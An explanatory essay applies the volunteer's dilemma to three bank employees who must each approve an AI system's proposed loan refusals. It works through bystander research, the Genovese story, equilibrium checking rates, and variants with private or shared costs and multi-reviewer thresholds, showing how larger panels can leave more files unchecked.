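# The volunteer's dilemma among reviewers of the same decision, and the chance that nobody checks

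## Why might a second reviewer give the first a reason not to look?

The volunteer's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A group needs one member to do something that takes effort, which benefits everyone, and the whole group loses if nobody does it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named the problem and stated it mathematically in 1985. It fits the review of decisions, where one careful look is often enough and each reviewer would rather spend the time on something else.

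Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system proposes refusing an applicant. The bank requires three employees, Ana, Ben and Carla, to each approve the refusal before the letter goes out. Each sees the file on a separate screen and can approve or object, and a single objection stops the refusal. Comparing the applicant's income records with the system's reasons takes perhaps twenty minutes. Pressing "approve" takes a second, and the bank's log looks the same whether or not the employee examined the records. A *check* is the twenty-minute examination, a *reviewer* is anyone who could make one, and *n* is the number of reviewers on a decision, which is three here.

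The usual argument for having three reviewers assumes that they miss errors independently of one another. Suppose that each reviewer really examines the file and catches 70% of wrong refusals. Each then misses 30% of the errors that got past the others, so out of 1,000 wrong refusals, 300 get past one reviewer, 90 past two and 27 past three. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for organisations in general, borrowing from a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's summary that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

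The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and engineers have long warned that failures seldom are. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) describe a common belief among program managers that a redundant component halves the chance of failure, which is true only when the components fail independently, "rarely the case". A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, adds that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables every copy at once. If one wrong refusal in ten rests on a false income figure in the file, at least a tenth of wrong refusals will pass however many people read it. Redundancy still generally lowers the chance of failure, as Paté-Cornell and her colleagues note, but by less than the simple calculation suggests.

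The 2.7% figure also assumes that Ana, Ben and Carla each check as carefully as they would alone. This is easy to overlook because machine parts satisfy it automatically. A relay works as well with a spare beside it as without one. Suppose instead that each reviewer, counting on the other two, opens the file only two times in five and otherwise just approves. Each then catches 28% of wrong refusals, and all three miss 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37%, compared with the 30% that one reviewer who always checked would miss.

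In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised the possibility that a second reviewer might give the first a reason not to look, which he called shirking. Norman (2004) recommends Sagan's paper in *With safety and security, more can be less* and adds his own example. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers. He may be right, but a single crash cannot settle the question, because a hundred diligent reviewers would also have missed the switches if they had all worked from the same faulty drawing.

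### From bystanders to a game

Better evidence that people do less when others could act comes from a staged epileptic seizure. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students alone in small rooms and told them they would discuss college life with other students over an intercom. Each session had one real participant, and a tape supplied the other voices. One voice mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not tell whether anybody else had gone for help. The experimenters varied how many other people the participant believed were listening, and timed how long the participant took to leave the room and report the emergency.

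Of the 13 students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the voice stopped. Of the 26 who believed one other person was listening, 62% reported it, as did 31% of the 13 who believed four others were listening. Response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The samples are small, but the differences are too large to be easily explained by chance.

The victim cares whether *anyone* comes. Darley and Latané gave the formula: if each of n bystanders helps with probability P, at least one of them helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Their percentages for the end of the seizure, put into that formula, give about 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. The fall in each person's willingness to help almost exactly cancelled the gain from having more people. The larger group would have been slower to help, since 45 seconds in, about half of the lone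 bystanders had acted, while none of those who believed four others were present had. But after the first minute the chance of some help was high in every condition. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that the groups in this calculation are extrapolations, since no session had two real bystanders who could both have failed to help.

Darley and Latané offered several reasons for the drop. Responsibility spreads over everyone present, and so does any blame for doing nothing. A bystander who cannot see the others may also assume that one of them is already acting. This reason applies most directly to Ana, who cannot see whether Ben has opened the file. It is less clear that the students reasoned this way. Those who believed others were listening said afterwards that the others' presence had made no difference to what they did. The experimenters had the impression that those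 who stayed in their rooms had never decided against helping and were still torn when the session ended. The experiment supports the claim that each person does less when others are there, but it supports much more weakly any account in which people weigh costs and benefits.

The research was a response to the murder of Kitty Genovese, whom a man stabbed to death in Queens, New York, in 1964. Two weeks after the murder, the *New York Times* reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour and none had phoned the police. The story became a fixture of psychology textbooks, but it was largely wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found in the trial records that three eyewitnesses had testified to seeing attacker and victim together, and none had reported seeing the stabbing. One of them had shouted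 and frightened the attacker off, and the second attack took place in a stairwell that none of them could see. The *Times* eventually conceded much of this in its obituary of the killer, which Oregon's Bend Bulletin reprinted as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016). The obituary said that the original article had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses and that two people did call the police after the attack. Manning and her co-authors add that the laboratory findings do not depend on the story.

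Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, took the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described and asked what would happen if people simply pursued their own interest. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of supplying what their members need in common. Diekmann's game shows this problem in a case where size should help, because one person's effort is enough for a group of any size. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy street. One phone call is enough to get it fixed, however many drivers pass. If somebody has already called, another call is wasted, but if every driver assumes that somebody has, the signal stays broken.

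### The payoffs

In the reviewers' version of the game, n reviewers each decide whether to check without knowing what the others are doing. If at least one checks, every reviewer gains a benefit *b*. Each reviewer who checks also bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody checks, everybody gets zero. A second check has the same cost *c* but adds nothing to anyone's benefit. For the bank's employees, *b* might stand for the complaint and the awkward inquiry that each of them avoids when a wrong refusal is caught before it goes out. The basic game leaves out that the AI system will often have been right and that a check can miss an error, both of which complicate the value of a check. As an example, let *b* be 10 and *c* be 2, so the cost ratio *c*/*b* is 0.2.

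| One reviewer's choice | No other reviewer checks | At least one other reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check | b − c = 8 | b − c = 8 |
| Approve without checking | 0 | b = 10 |

If Ana reviews alone, only the middle column applies. She gets 8 for checking and 0 for not checking, so she opens the file. Once Ben has the same file, the right-hand column also becomes possible, and there Ana does better by leaving the file closed. If she thinks it 90% likely that Ben will look, she can expect 9 from approving without checking, against a certain 8 from checking. This can influence her even if she is neither lazy nor indifferent to the applicant. Economists call it *free-riding* when someone leaves work to others while sharing in its benefit.

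The temptation depends on what Ana believes about the others. Should she learn that Ben and Carla are both on holiday and have told the system to approve everything, she is back in the middle column and will check for purely selfish reasons. No choice is best for her whatever the others do, or, in the usual term, she has no dominant strategy. (That holds because c is smaller than b. A check that cost more than 10 would not be worth making even for a reviewer who was certain that nobody else would look.)

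A reviewer's best choice depends on what she expects her colleague to do, which separates this game from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. There, the police hold two suspects apart, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. A suspect therefore doesn't need to guess what the other will do, whereas two equally selfish reviewers with different guesses about their colleagues can reasonably act in opposite ways. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argues that the two games also differ in what counts as cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative choice is the same whatever the other player does, but in general it can depend on what the others choose. Researchers have routinely called volunteering "cooperation", but if Ben is already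 checking, a check by Ana lowers her payoff by 2 and helps nobody.

### Exactly one checker

Game theorists look for stable outcomes called *Nash equilibria*, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. A *pure* strategy is a definite choice, either to check or not to check, and a pure equilibrium is made up of such choices.

With three reviewers, nobody checking is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise their payoff from 0 to 8 by checking. If all three check, Ana could raise hers from 8 to 10 by stopping, since Ben and Carla would still check the file. The same goes for either checker when two of them check. If only Ana checks, she would drop from 8 to 0 by stopping, and Ben and Carla would each drop from 10 to 8 by checking too, so nobody has a reason to change. The same is true when Ben or Carla is the only checker. In general, the game with n reviewers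 has n pure equilibria, each with exactly one reviewer checking.

The three reviewers' combined payoff is highest, at 28, when exactly one of them checks. It falls to 26 when two check, 24 when all three do, and 0 when none does. But each reviewer prefers the equilibria in which someone else checks. Raub describes this as a bargaining problem, and the rules of the game allow no bargaining. If the reviewers drew lots, each would check one time in three and average 9.33, which is better than the 8 that comes from always checking. But they would have to agree on the lottery and abide by its result, and they are choosing separately. Diekmann concluded that there is a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can talk freely first.

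A cautious reviewer can guarantee a payoff of 8 by checking. If all three reviewers are cautious, the file gets three checks and the bank gets the protection its rules were meant to provide. But once Carla works out that Ana and Ben are cautious, she has good reason to stop checking.

The bank's procedure doesn't assign the check to any one of the three reviewers. They have the same job, the same file and the same two buttons, but in every pure equilibrium they behave differently from one another. To behave alike in equilibrium, each must choose at random whether to check a file, which game theorists call a *mixed* strategy. The game has only one equilibrium in which every reviewer checks with the same probability p. That p is strictly between 0 and 1, so nobody will check some of the files.

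## How often does each reviewer check, and how often does nobody?

Ana will leave her choice to chance only if checking and simply approving are equally good for her on average, because otherwise she would always choose the better one. This condition is enough to work out p.

Suppose that each of the other reviewers checks with probability p. There are n − 1 of them and they choose independently, so the chance that none of them checks is (1 − p)^(n−1). If Ana checks, she gets b − c for certain. If she only approves, she gets b when at least one of the others checks and zero when none does, which averages out at b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]. The two payoffs have to be equal:

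b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

Subtracting b from both sides and reversing the signs gives

c = b(1 − p)^(n−1)

and dividing by b and taking the (n − 1)th root gives

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Ana's check makes a difference only when nobody else checks, so its average value is b times the chance that nobody else does. The middle equation sets this value equal to the cost c, which makes her indifferent between checking and skipping. If b is 10 and c is 2, the chance that all the others skip the file must be one in five. For three reviewers that means (1 − p)² = 0.2, so each of them skips about 45% of files and checks about 55%.

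All n reviewers skip a file with probability (1 − p)^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), which is 8.9% for three reviewers. If the bank sends Ana, Ben and Carla 1,000 proposed refusals, about 89 will get all three approvals without anyone opening the income records, whereas Ana would check all 1,000 if she were the only reviewer.

Suppose the bank responds by adding a fourth reviewer, Dan. If all four checked 55% of the time, the chance that nobody checks would fall to 4%. But the other three would then all skip a file only 8.9% of the time, so Ana's check would be worth 0.89 on average and still cost 2. She would do better to stop checking, and so would the others. The four are back in equilibrium only when each checks 42% of files, which returns the chance that the other three all skip a file to 20%. The chance that all four skip it is then 11.7%.

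The chance that nobody checks a file rises with the size of the group. It equals the chance that all the others skip the file multiplied by the chance that Ana skips it too. Because Ana is indifferent between checking and skipping, the first chance stays at c/b however many colleagues she has. The second rises as the group grows, because p falls. In a very large group Ana skips nearly every file, so the chance that nobody checks approaches c/b.

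| Reviewers | Each checks (c/b = 0.2) | Nobody checks | Average number of checks | Each checks (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody checks | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% | 1.60 | 50% | 25.0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% | 1.66 | 29% | 35.4% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% | 1.66 | 16% | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% | 1.64 | 7% | 46.3% | 0.74 |
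| Limit | 0% | 20% | 1.61 | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |

The right-hand half of the table might describe the same bank if a check took fifty minutes instead of twenty. Adding a second reviewer then leaves a quarter of the files unchecked. The probability that nobody checks is much lower when the cost ratio is small. For a ratio of 0.1, *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) gives 1% for two people, 5.6% for five and 7.7% for ten. One of Guha's examples is close to the reviewers' situation: a panel of experts who all want the best decision but find it tiresome to pay attention.

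The equilibrium predicts that in larger groups each person checks less often and it is more likely that nobody checks. Kopányi-Peuker calls the first prediction intuitive and the second unintuitive. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes both as fairly robust to changes in the game, but adds that experiments support the first and typically fail to support the second.

### How many checks a file gets

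At a cost ratio of 0.2, three reviewers make an average of 1.66 checks per file, though each file needs only one. Because none of them knows what the others are doing, they duplicate work on more than half the files and still leave some unchecked. About 9% of files get no check, 33% get one, 41% get two and 17% get three.

The average number of checks per file hardly changes as the group grows. Taking logarithms of the condition (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b gives −(n − 1) ln(1 − p) = ln(b/c). In a large group p is small, so −ln(1 − p) is close to p, and the average number of checks, np, approaches ln(b/c). For a cost ratio of 0.2, that is about 1.6, whether the group has fifty members or five thousand. The number of checks on a file then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. With an average of ln(b/c), the Poisson probability that nobody checks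 is exactly c/b, which matches the limit in the table.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse games in which the group benefits only if at least k people contribute. The reviewers' game is the case where k is 1. In that case, their condition for very large groups gives an average of ln(b/c) contributors. They also work out whether the average rises or falls towards that limit. For the reviewers, this depends on whether the cost ratio c/b is below or above about 0.135. Below it, the average rises slowly in large groups. At a ratio of 0.1, two reviewers make 1.8 checks per file and a very large group makes 2.3. Above it, the average eventually falls. At 0.2 it peaks at 1.66 with four reviewers, and at 0.5 it falls with each reviewer added after the second, so ten reviewers together make fewer checks on average than one would alone.

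### When does adding people backfire?

If each of n reviewers independently checks with probability p, the chance that nobody checks is (1 − p)^n, whatever their reasons for checking or not. This chance rises with n exactly when −n ln(1 − p) falls, and for small p that quantity is close to np. So when p is small, adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody checks if p falls faster than roughly 1/n, for example if doubling the group cuts each person's probability of checking by more than half.

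The rough rule fails when p is large. When the number of reviewers rises from two to three at a cost ratio of 0.2, p falls more slowly than 1/n, so the average number of checks rises slightly. The probability that nobody checks still more than doubles, because −n ln(1 − p) drops from 3.2 to 2.4. The average number of checks doesn't determine how often nobody checks. For example, one reviewer who always checks and two who each independently check half the time make the same number of checks on average, but the pair skips a quarter of the files.

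Darley and Latané's seizure experiment is a convenient test of the exact rule. If p is the share of students who reported the seizure before the victim's voice stopped, −n ln(1 − p) is 1.90, 1.94 and 1.86 for groups of n = 1, 2 and 5 students. Because this value is nearly constant, the estimated chance that at least one student would report it is too.

Whether a group does better than a lone reviewer depends on how often the lone reviewer checks. In the game a lone reviewer always checks, so any larger group that randomises must do worse. Real people sometimes skip files even when they know that nobody else will look. If Ana alone would check 90% of files, a group of three would match her if each member checked 54% of the time. Each member would need to check 37% of the time in a group of five and 21% in a group of ten. The equilibrium figures for a cost ratio of 0.2 are 55%, 33% and 16%,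 so three reviewers would do very slightly better than Ana, and five or ten would do worse.

### What the reviewers get out of it

Checking gives Ana a payoff of b − c, or 8, and not checking gives her the same on average, so her average payoff is 8. She could get that for certain by checking every file. Diekmann complained in his original paper that the mixed equilibrium "yields very low payoffs", no better than that safe choice.

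The payoff is also the same for every group size from two upwards, as Nöldeke and Peña point out. Ana always does 2 worse than she would if someone else checked every file, but the make-up of the loss changes. With three reviewers, 1.11 of it is the effort of her own checks and 0.89 is her share of the harm from files that nobody checked. With ten reviewers, effort accounts for only 0.33 and unchecked files for 1.67. In the larger group she does less work but suffers more bad outcomes, and by her own values the two changes cancel out. They don't cancel out for the applicant, who does none of the checking and whose interests enter the game only through the reviewers' *b*. Reviewers who behave like this would have no reason to object when the bank enlarges the panel, even though more files would then go out unchecked.

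The three reviewers could do better without talking to one another if they all used the same probability of checking, chosen to give each of them the highest average payoff. Each would check 74% of the time, the chance that nobody checks would fall from 8.9% to 1.7%, and each reviewer would average 8.34. With ten reviewers, the best common probability is 35%, and the chance that nobody checks is 1.3%. Large groups therefore fail because each reviewer weighs the burden of a check against her own benefit and ignores what the check is worth to the others, not simply because people choose at random without coordinating.

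Diekmann called this solution "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing as if everybody like you will choose the same way. It is not an equilibrium, although Diekmann thought it might resolve the dilemma. If Ben and Carla each check 74% of the time, they both skip a file only 6.7% of the time, so Ana can average 9.33 by never checking.

### Would reviewers really behave this way?

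All of these numbers come from the symmetric mixed equilibrium, but the game has others. These include the pure equilibria with exactly one checker and, as Kopányi-Peuker notes, others in which some players never volunteer and the rest do so at random. For example, Carla might never check while Ana and Ben each check 80% of files, as they would if they were the only two reviewers. Carla then expects 9.6 and would get only 8 by checking, so she has no reason to start.

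With three reviewers, the probability that nobody checks is 0 if one person does all the checking, 4% if two people randomise and 8.9% if all three do. The symmetric equilibrium leaves more files unchecked than any other equilibrium, for groups of every size. The probability depends on how many people think they might have to check, so ten names on an approval form do no harm if everybody knows that nine of those people never check.

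The argument for using the symmetric equilibrium anyway is that nothing in the game tells the reviewers apart, so Ben and Carla can't know that Ana is the one who will check. Nöldeke and Peña treat the resulting coordination failure as unavoidable when players can't identify roles, and they describe this as the standard justification in evolutionary game theory for considering only equilibria in which everybody uses the same strategy. Diekmann's *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993) states more formally that a theory will select the mixed equilibrium in the symmetric game if its answer must not depend on how the players are numbered. He cites the 1988 theory of the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten as an example.

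The equilibrium is an odd description of how a person reasons, though. When Ben and Carla each check 55% of files, Ana gets 8 on average whatever share she checks, so she has no reason to choose 55%. Her choosing 55% does keep Ben and Carla indifferent, but she gains nothing from that. If she believed that they checked slightly more than 55% of files, her best choice would be never to check, and if slightly less, always to check. Always checking also guarantees her 8, while randomising gives her the same average with a risk of getting nothing. Under an earlier theory of Harsanyi's, from 1977, all three would check for this reason.

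One answer is that nobody needs to randomise. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), describes such an equilibrium as either a steady state in which people's choices follow probabilistic rules or a case in which players are uncertain what their opponents will do. On the second reading, the 55% is Ben's and Carla's estimate of whether Ana will check, and she may already have decided.

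To picture the steady state, suppose the bank draws each set of three reviewers at random from a large pool in which about 55% of people always check and the rest never do. A set will then contain no checker 8.9% of the time, the same as before. If the share of checkers fell below 55%, reviewers would do better by checking, and people who noticed this would start to check. If the share rose above 55%, the habit of not checking would spread. Nöldeke and Peña use the same kind of stability to decide which of several symmetric equilibria deserves attention in their wider family of games.

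Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered a different answer. Suppose each reviewer's cost of checking varies slightly around 2 from file to file, perhaps because she slept badly or knows the applicant's industry, and only she knows what it is. Say that each cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, independently of the others. Ana then has a definite best policy, which is to check whenever her cost is below some cut-off. Her behaviour looks random to her colleagues because they can't see her cost.

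A reviewer whose cost is exactly at the cut-off expects a check to be worth what it costs, so the cut-off equals 10(1 − p)², where p is the chance that a colleague's cost falls below it. This gives a cut-off of 2.02. Each reviewer checks 55.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% in the original game, and nobody checks 9.1% of the files. As the range of costs shrinks towards 2, the behaviour converges on the mixed equilibrium. It stays close even when costs range from 1 to 3, with each reviewer checking 54% of files and nobody checking 9.5%. The political scientist Tasos Kalandrakis later proved a result of this kind for games in which a group needs a minimum number of contributors.

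Harsanyi's argument answers the objection that nobody has a reason to randomise, since in his version every reviewer strictly prefers what she does on nearly every file. It does not show that reviewers will end up in the symmetric equilibrium. With costs between 1.8 and 2.2, it is still an equilibrium for Ana always to check and the others never to check, because even at a cost of 2.2 she does better by checking if nobody else will.

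The argument also assumes that the private differences are independent. If a month-end backlog raised everybody's cost to 5 on the same day, and everybody knew it, the three reviewers would play the game with a cost ratio of 0.5, and 35% of that day's files would go unchecked.

The objection that the pure equilibria are better for the group is harder to answer. When Ana does all the checking, she gets 8, the same as her average in the mixed equilibrium, while Ben and Carla each get 10 instead of 8. In a group of ten, nine people would gain and nobody would lose. But the reviewers would first have to solve the bargaining problem of who checks, and the basic game gives them no way to do that.

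Whether that is true of a real panel depends on how the bank runs it. Reviewers whom a computer picks at random from a department of hundreds, and who never learn who else had the file, are close to the theory's identical strangers, unlike three colleagues who share an office. Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge that their assumption fails when the same people interact repeatedly, because people can then base their choices on what happened before. Even on a single file, the alphabetical order of names on the screen might be enough to single Ana out, if all three expected it to. Large and visible differences in cost give a stronger hint about who will check, and in that case the mixed equilibrium leads to predictions that Diekmann called paradoxical.

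## Does the result survive when reviewers differ or share the work?

In the basic game, checking is equally burdensome for all reviewers, each one who checks does the whole job, everyone knows how many colleagues have the file, and one check is enough. Few real panels meet all of these conditions. Relaxing them can slow, stop or reverse the rise in the probability that nobody checks.

### Costs that only the reviewer knows

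Harsanyi's private differences in cost barely changed the outcome, but they were small. Real differences can be larger. A reviewer who spent ten years lending to farmers may check a farm's accounts quickly, while a colleague with a headache and forty files waiting struggles with every page. Suppose each reviewer's cost on each file is an independent random draw that only that reviewer sees, and let F(x) be the chance that the cost is x or less.

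As in Harsanyi's version, each reviewer checks when their own cost is no higher than a cut-off x. A colleague skips the file with probability 1 − F(x), and all n − 1 colleagues skip it with probability (1 − F(x))^(n−1). For a reviewer whose cost is exactly at the cut-off, a check is worth what it costs:

b(1 − F(x))^(n−1) = x

This is the indifference condition of the basic game with x in place of c and F(x) in place of p. The nobody-checks probability is then

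(1 − F(x))^n = (x/b)(1 − F(x))

The chance that nobody checks the file is the chance that all of Ana's colleagues skip it times the chance that Ana does. In the basic game, the first factor stays at c/b as more colleagues join, so the product rises as Ana checks less. With private costs, the cut-off falls as more colleagues join. The first factor shrinks while the second grows, and either change can be larger, so the product can rise or fall.

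In very large groups the cut-off falls towards the lowest possible cost. If it stayed a fixed distance above that cost, each colleague would check with at least some fixed probability, so somebody would almost certainly check. Ana's own check would then be worth almost nothing, and she would not check if her cost were at the cut-off. The probability that nobody checks therefore approaches the lowest possible cost divided by b, whatever the average cost is.

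The table gives the nobody-checks probability when b is 10 and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere in the range shown.

| Reviewers | Costs from 0 to 10 | Costs from 0 to 20 | Costs from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 24% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 14% | 23% | 11.2% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With costs from 0 to 10, two reviewers have a cut-off of 5, so each skips half the files and both skip a quarter of them. Every reviewer after the second lowers the probability that nobody checks, whereas in the basic result each added reviewer raises it. A lone reviewer still does better than any panel, because no cost exceeds 10, so she checks every file. The bank would need about 55 reviewers on each file to reduce the probability to 5%, and about 450 to reduce it to 1%.

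When costs run from 0 to 20, half the files cost more to check than a check is worth, even to a reviewer working alone. Each added reviewer then helps, starting with the second, because that reviewer may find the file easy.

The last column has the same average cost as the basic example. The probability that nobody checks rises until there are about eight reviewers, then falls slowly towards 10%, but stays above the 6.3% for a pair. This column may be the closest to the bank's situation, because the fall towards zero in the other two columns depends on somebody being able to do the check with almost no effort. An expert might compare the documents in ten minutes instead of twenty, but the check would rarely take anyone almost no time.

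### Better for the reviewers, worse for the applicant

Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, study private costs of this kind and ask how well off group members are, whereas earlier theory covered only whether somebody volunteers. They find that the probability of success may fall as the group grows, but no member's welfare falls, whatever their cost, and members with high enough costs strictly gain.

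A reviewer whose cost is below the cut-off x checks and gets b minus that cost. A reviewer with a higher cost skips the file and gets b unless all the others skip it too, for an average of b − x. Each reviewer therefore loses their own cost or x, whichever is smaller. Adding colleagues lowers the cut-off, so those with high costs lose less, and those who still check lose the same as before. In a very large group, everybody's loss approaches the lowest possible cost. Battaglini and Palfrey note in their 2024 working paper that a single player with the lowest cost and nobody to free-ride on would get the same payoff.

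In the example with costs from 0 to 10, a lone reviewer's average payoff is 5, since she checks every file at an average cost of 5. The average is 6.25 each for two reviewers and 8.40 each for ten. If the bank let its reviewers vote on panel size, they would choose the largest panel on offer. But the chance that the applicant's file goes unchecked is 0% with one reviewer, 25% with two and 14% with ten. Battaglini and Palfrey measure the welfare of the group's members, which makes sense when the members are the ones who need the public good. In a review panel, the applicant has the most at stake but is outside the group, so a rise in the members' welfare is poor evidence that a larger panel is better.

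### Differences that everybody can see

Suppose instead that everyone knows who finds checking easy. The bank trains Ana until a check costs her 1, while Ben and Carla still pay 2. In one equilibrium Ana checks every file and the others check none, and her lower cost gives all three an obvious reason to expect it. There is still an equilibrium in which all three randomise, but in it, strangely, Ana checks less often than Ben or Carla.

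Ana is willing to randomise only if the chance that Ben and Carla both skip the file equals her own cost ratio, which is now 0.1, so they must skip less than before. Ben's cost ratio is still 0.2, so the chance that Ana and Carla both skip must stay at 0.2. Since Carla now skips less, Ana must skip more. Ana therefore checks 37% of files and Ben and Carla each check 68%, compared with 55% for all three before the training. Lowering Ana's cost of checking has made her check less often. Her share would fall to zero as her cost fell towards 0.4, and below that there is no equilibrium in which all three randomise.

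Differences in stakes work the same way, because only the ratio of cost to benefit matters. If Ana's cost of checking stayed at 2 but the bank put her name on the refusal letter, doubling her loss from an uncaught error, she would again check 37% of files in this equilibrium.

Diekmann analyzed games of this kind in a 1993 paper. In *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, Healy and Pate retell his example, in which three bystanders see somebody drowning and only one of them can swim. The mixed equilibrium predicts that the non-swimmers will attempt the rescue. People seem unlikely to behave this way, which is a good reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium whenever the differences are large and visible. When costs are private, this problem doesn't arise, because the reviewers with low costs are the ones who check.

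Adding a reviewer still raises the chance that nobody checks in the equilibrium where everyone randomises, as long as such an equilibrium exists. If the burden of checking is 1 for Ana and 2 for each of the others, the chance is 2.0% for Ana and Ben, 6.3% when Carla joins them and 9.3% when Dan joins too. In the group of four, Ana checks only 7% of files. If everyone instead expects Ana to do the checking, the chance is zero for a group of any size.

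### Splitting the cost of a check

Reviewers might also divide the work. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyse a version in which the volunteers split the cost equally, so two volunteers each bear c/2 and three each bear c/3. In one of their examples, which resembles a review panel, a university committee is deciding whether to spend money on research or on student activities, and any professor can veto the spending on students. A veto makes a professor unpopular with students, but less so if colleagues veto as well. The bank's employees might face a similar penalty for objecting if the department head dislikes delays.

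If each of n reviewers checks with probability p, a reviewer who checks pays c[1 − (1 − p)^n]/(np) on average, because others may be sharing the bill. Setting this equal to the value of the check gives the equilibrium:

b(1 − p)^(n−1) = c[1 − (1 − p)^n]/(np)

With a benefit b of 10 and a cost c of 2, the probability that nobody checks is 1.2% for two reviewers, 2.8% for three and 5.7% for ten if those who check share the cost. If each checker bears the full cost, the figures are 4.0%, 8.9% and 16.7%. With sharing, the probability still rises with every added reviewer, but towards 7% instead of 20%. Weesie and Franzen prove that it rises whatever the cost and benefit, and that sharing never raises the chance that someone checks by more than about 21 percentage points.

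Cost sharing also removes the previous section's objection that a reviewer could get the equilibrium payoff for certain by always checking. In the shared game, the equilibrium payoff is higher than the amount a reviewer can guarantee that way, at 8.89 each for two reviewers and 9.24 each for ten. Larger panels therefore leave the reviewers better off, although the applicant's file is more likely to go unchecked.

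Drawing one volunteer at random to do all the work has the same effect as splitting it equally among the volunteers, if the reviewers are indifferent to risk. The bank's software could ask who is willing to check a file and draw one name from those who say yes. People who dislike risk would volunteer less often under this lottery than under an equal split. Weesie and Franzen point out that all the players would be better off committing in advance to a draw among everybody, including those who wouldn't volunteer.

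Larger groups become more likely to check only when sharing cuts the cost much more steeply. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, let each volunteer's cost fall exponentially with the number of volunteers. They find that success may become more likely in larger groups if the cost is low enough. Suppose the cost is 20% of the benefit for a lone volunteer, 4% each for two and 0.8% each for three. The probability that nobody checks is then already small with two reviewers, at 0.23%. It peaks at 0.27% with three and falls to 0.11% with ten. If a lone volunteer's cost is half the benefit, the probability still rises from 11% with two reviewers to 23% with ten.

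The assumption also describes reading a file poorly. A check that takes one person twenty minutes would have to take two people four minutes each and three people 48 seconds each, so three people would finish it with less than two and a half minutes of combined work. The assumption describes the risk of retaliation better. A manager can punish one employee who objects far more easily than three, so steep cost sharing is at least plausible if fear of the manager is the main deterrent to objecting.

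### When one check is not enough

Suppose the bank stops a refusal only if two reviewers object. Ana then can't stop the letter by herself if Ben and Carla simply approve, so nobody checking becomes an equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña prove that this is true whenever the group needs more than one contributor, and that if checking takes little enough effort, there are also two equilibria in which everybody randomises.

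With three reviewers and a cost ratio of 0.2, Ana's check matters only when exactly one of the other two checks, so the condition is 2p(1 − p) = 0.2. It holds when p is 89% and when p is 11%. The higher value is stable, meaning that small departures from it tend to correct themselves. The lower value is a tipping point. If reviewers shift toward whichever choice serves them better and the rate of checking falls below 11%, a check is too unlikely to matter to be worth making, and the rate falls to zero.

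Nöldeke and Peña focus on the highest of these equilibria, which is also the best for the group, and show that the group's chance of success there still falls with every added member. The chance of getting fewer than two checks is 3.5% with three reviewers, 13% with five and 21% with ten, and it approaches 28% as the group grows. The members' payoff also falls, whereas in the basic game it is the same for every group of two or more.

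At a higher cost ratio, adding reviewers can end checking altogether. At a ratio of 0.4, three reviewers produce fewer than two checks 19% of the time, and seven do so 63% of the time. With eight, nobody checks in the only equilibrium where all reviewers behave alike. Nöldeke and Peña use "critical group size" for the largest group in which such an equilibrium can still include some checking. There is no such limit when the cost ratio is low enough.

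The results above keep the required number of checks fixed as the panel grows. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, instead fix the number of people who may skip. For the bank, that would be a rule that at most one reviewer on a file may approve it unread. Each reviewer then checks more often as the panel grows. At a cost ratio of 0.2, each checks 89% of the time with three reviewers and 92% with four, and the rate approaches 100% in larger panels. The chance that more than one reviewer skips falls slightly, from 3.5% with three reviewers towards 2.8%. At a cost ratio of 0.36, that chance rises from 14% towards 19%.

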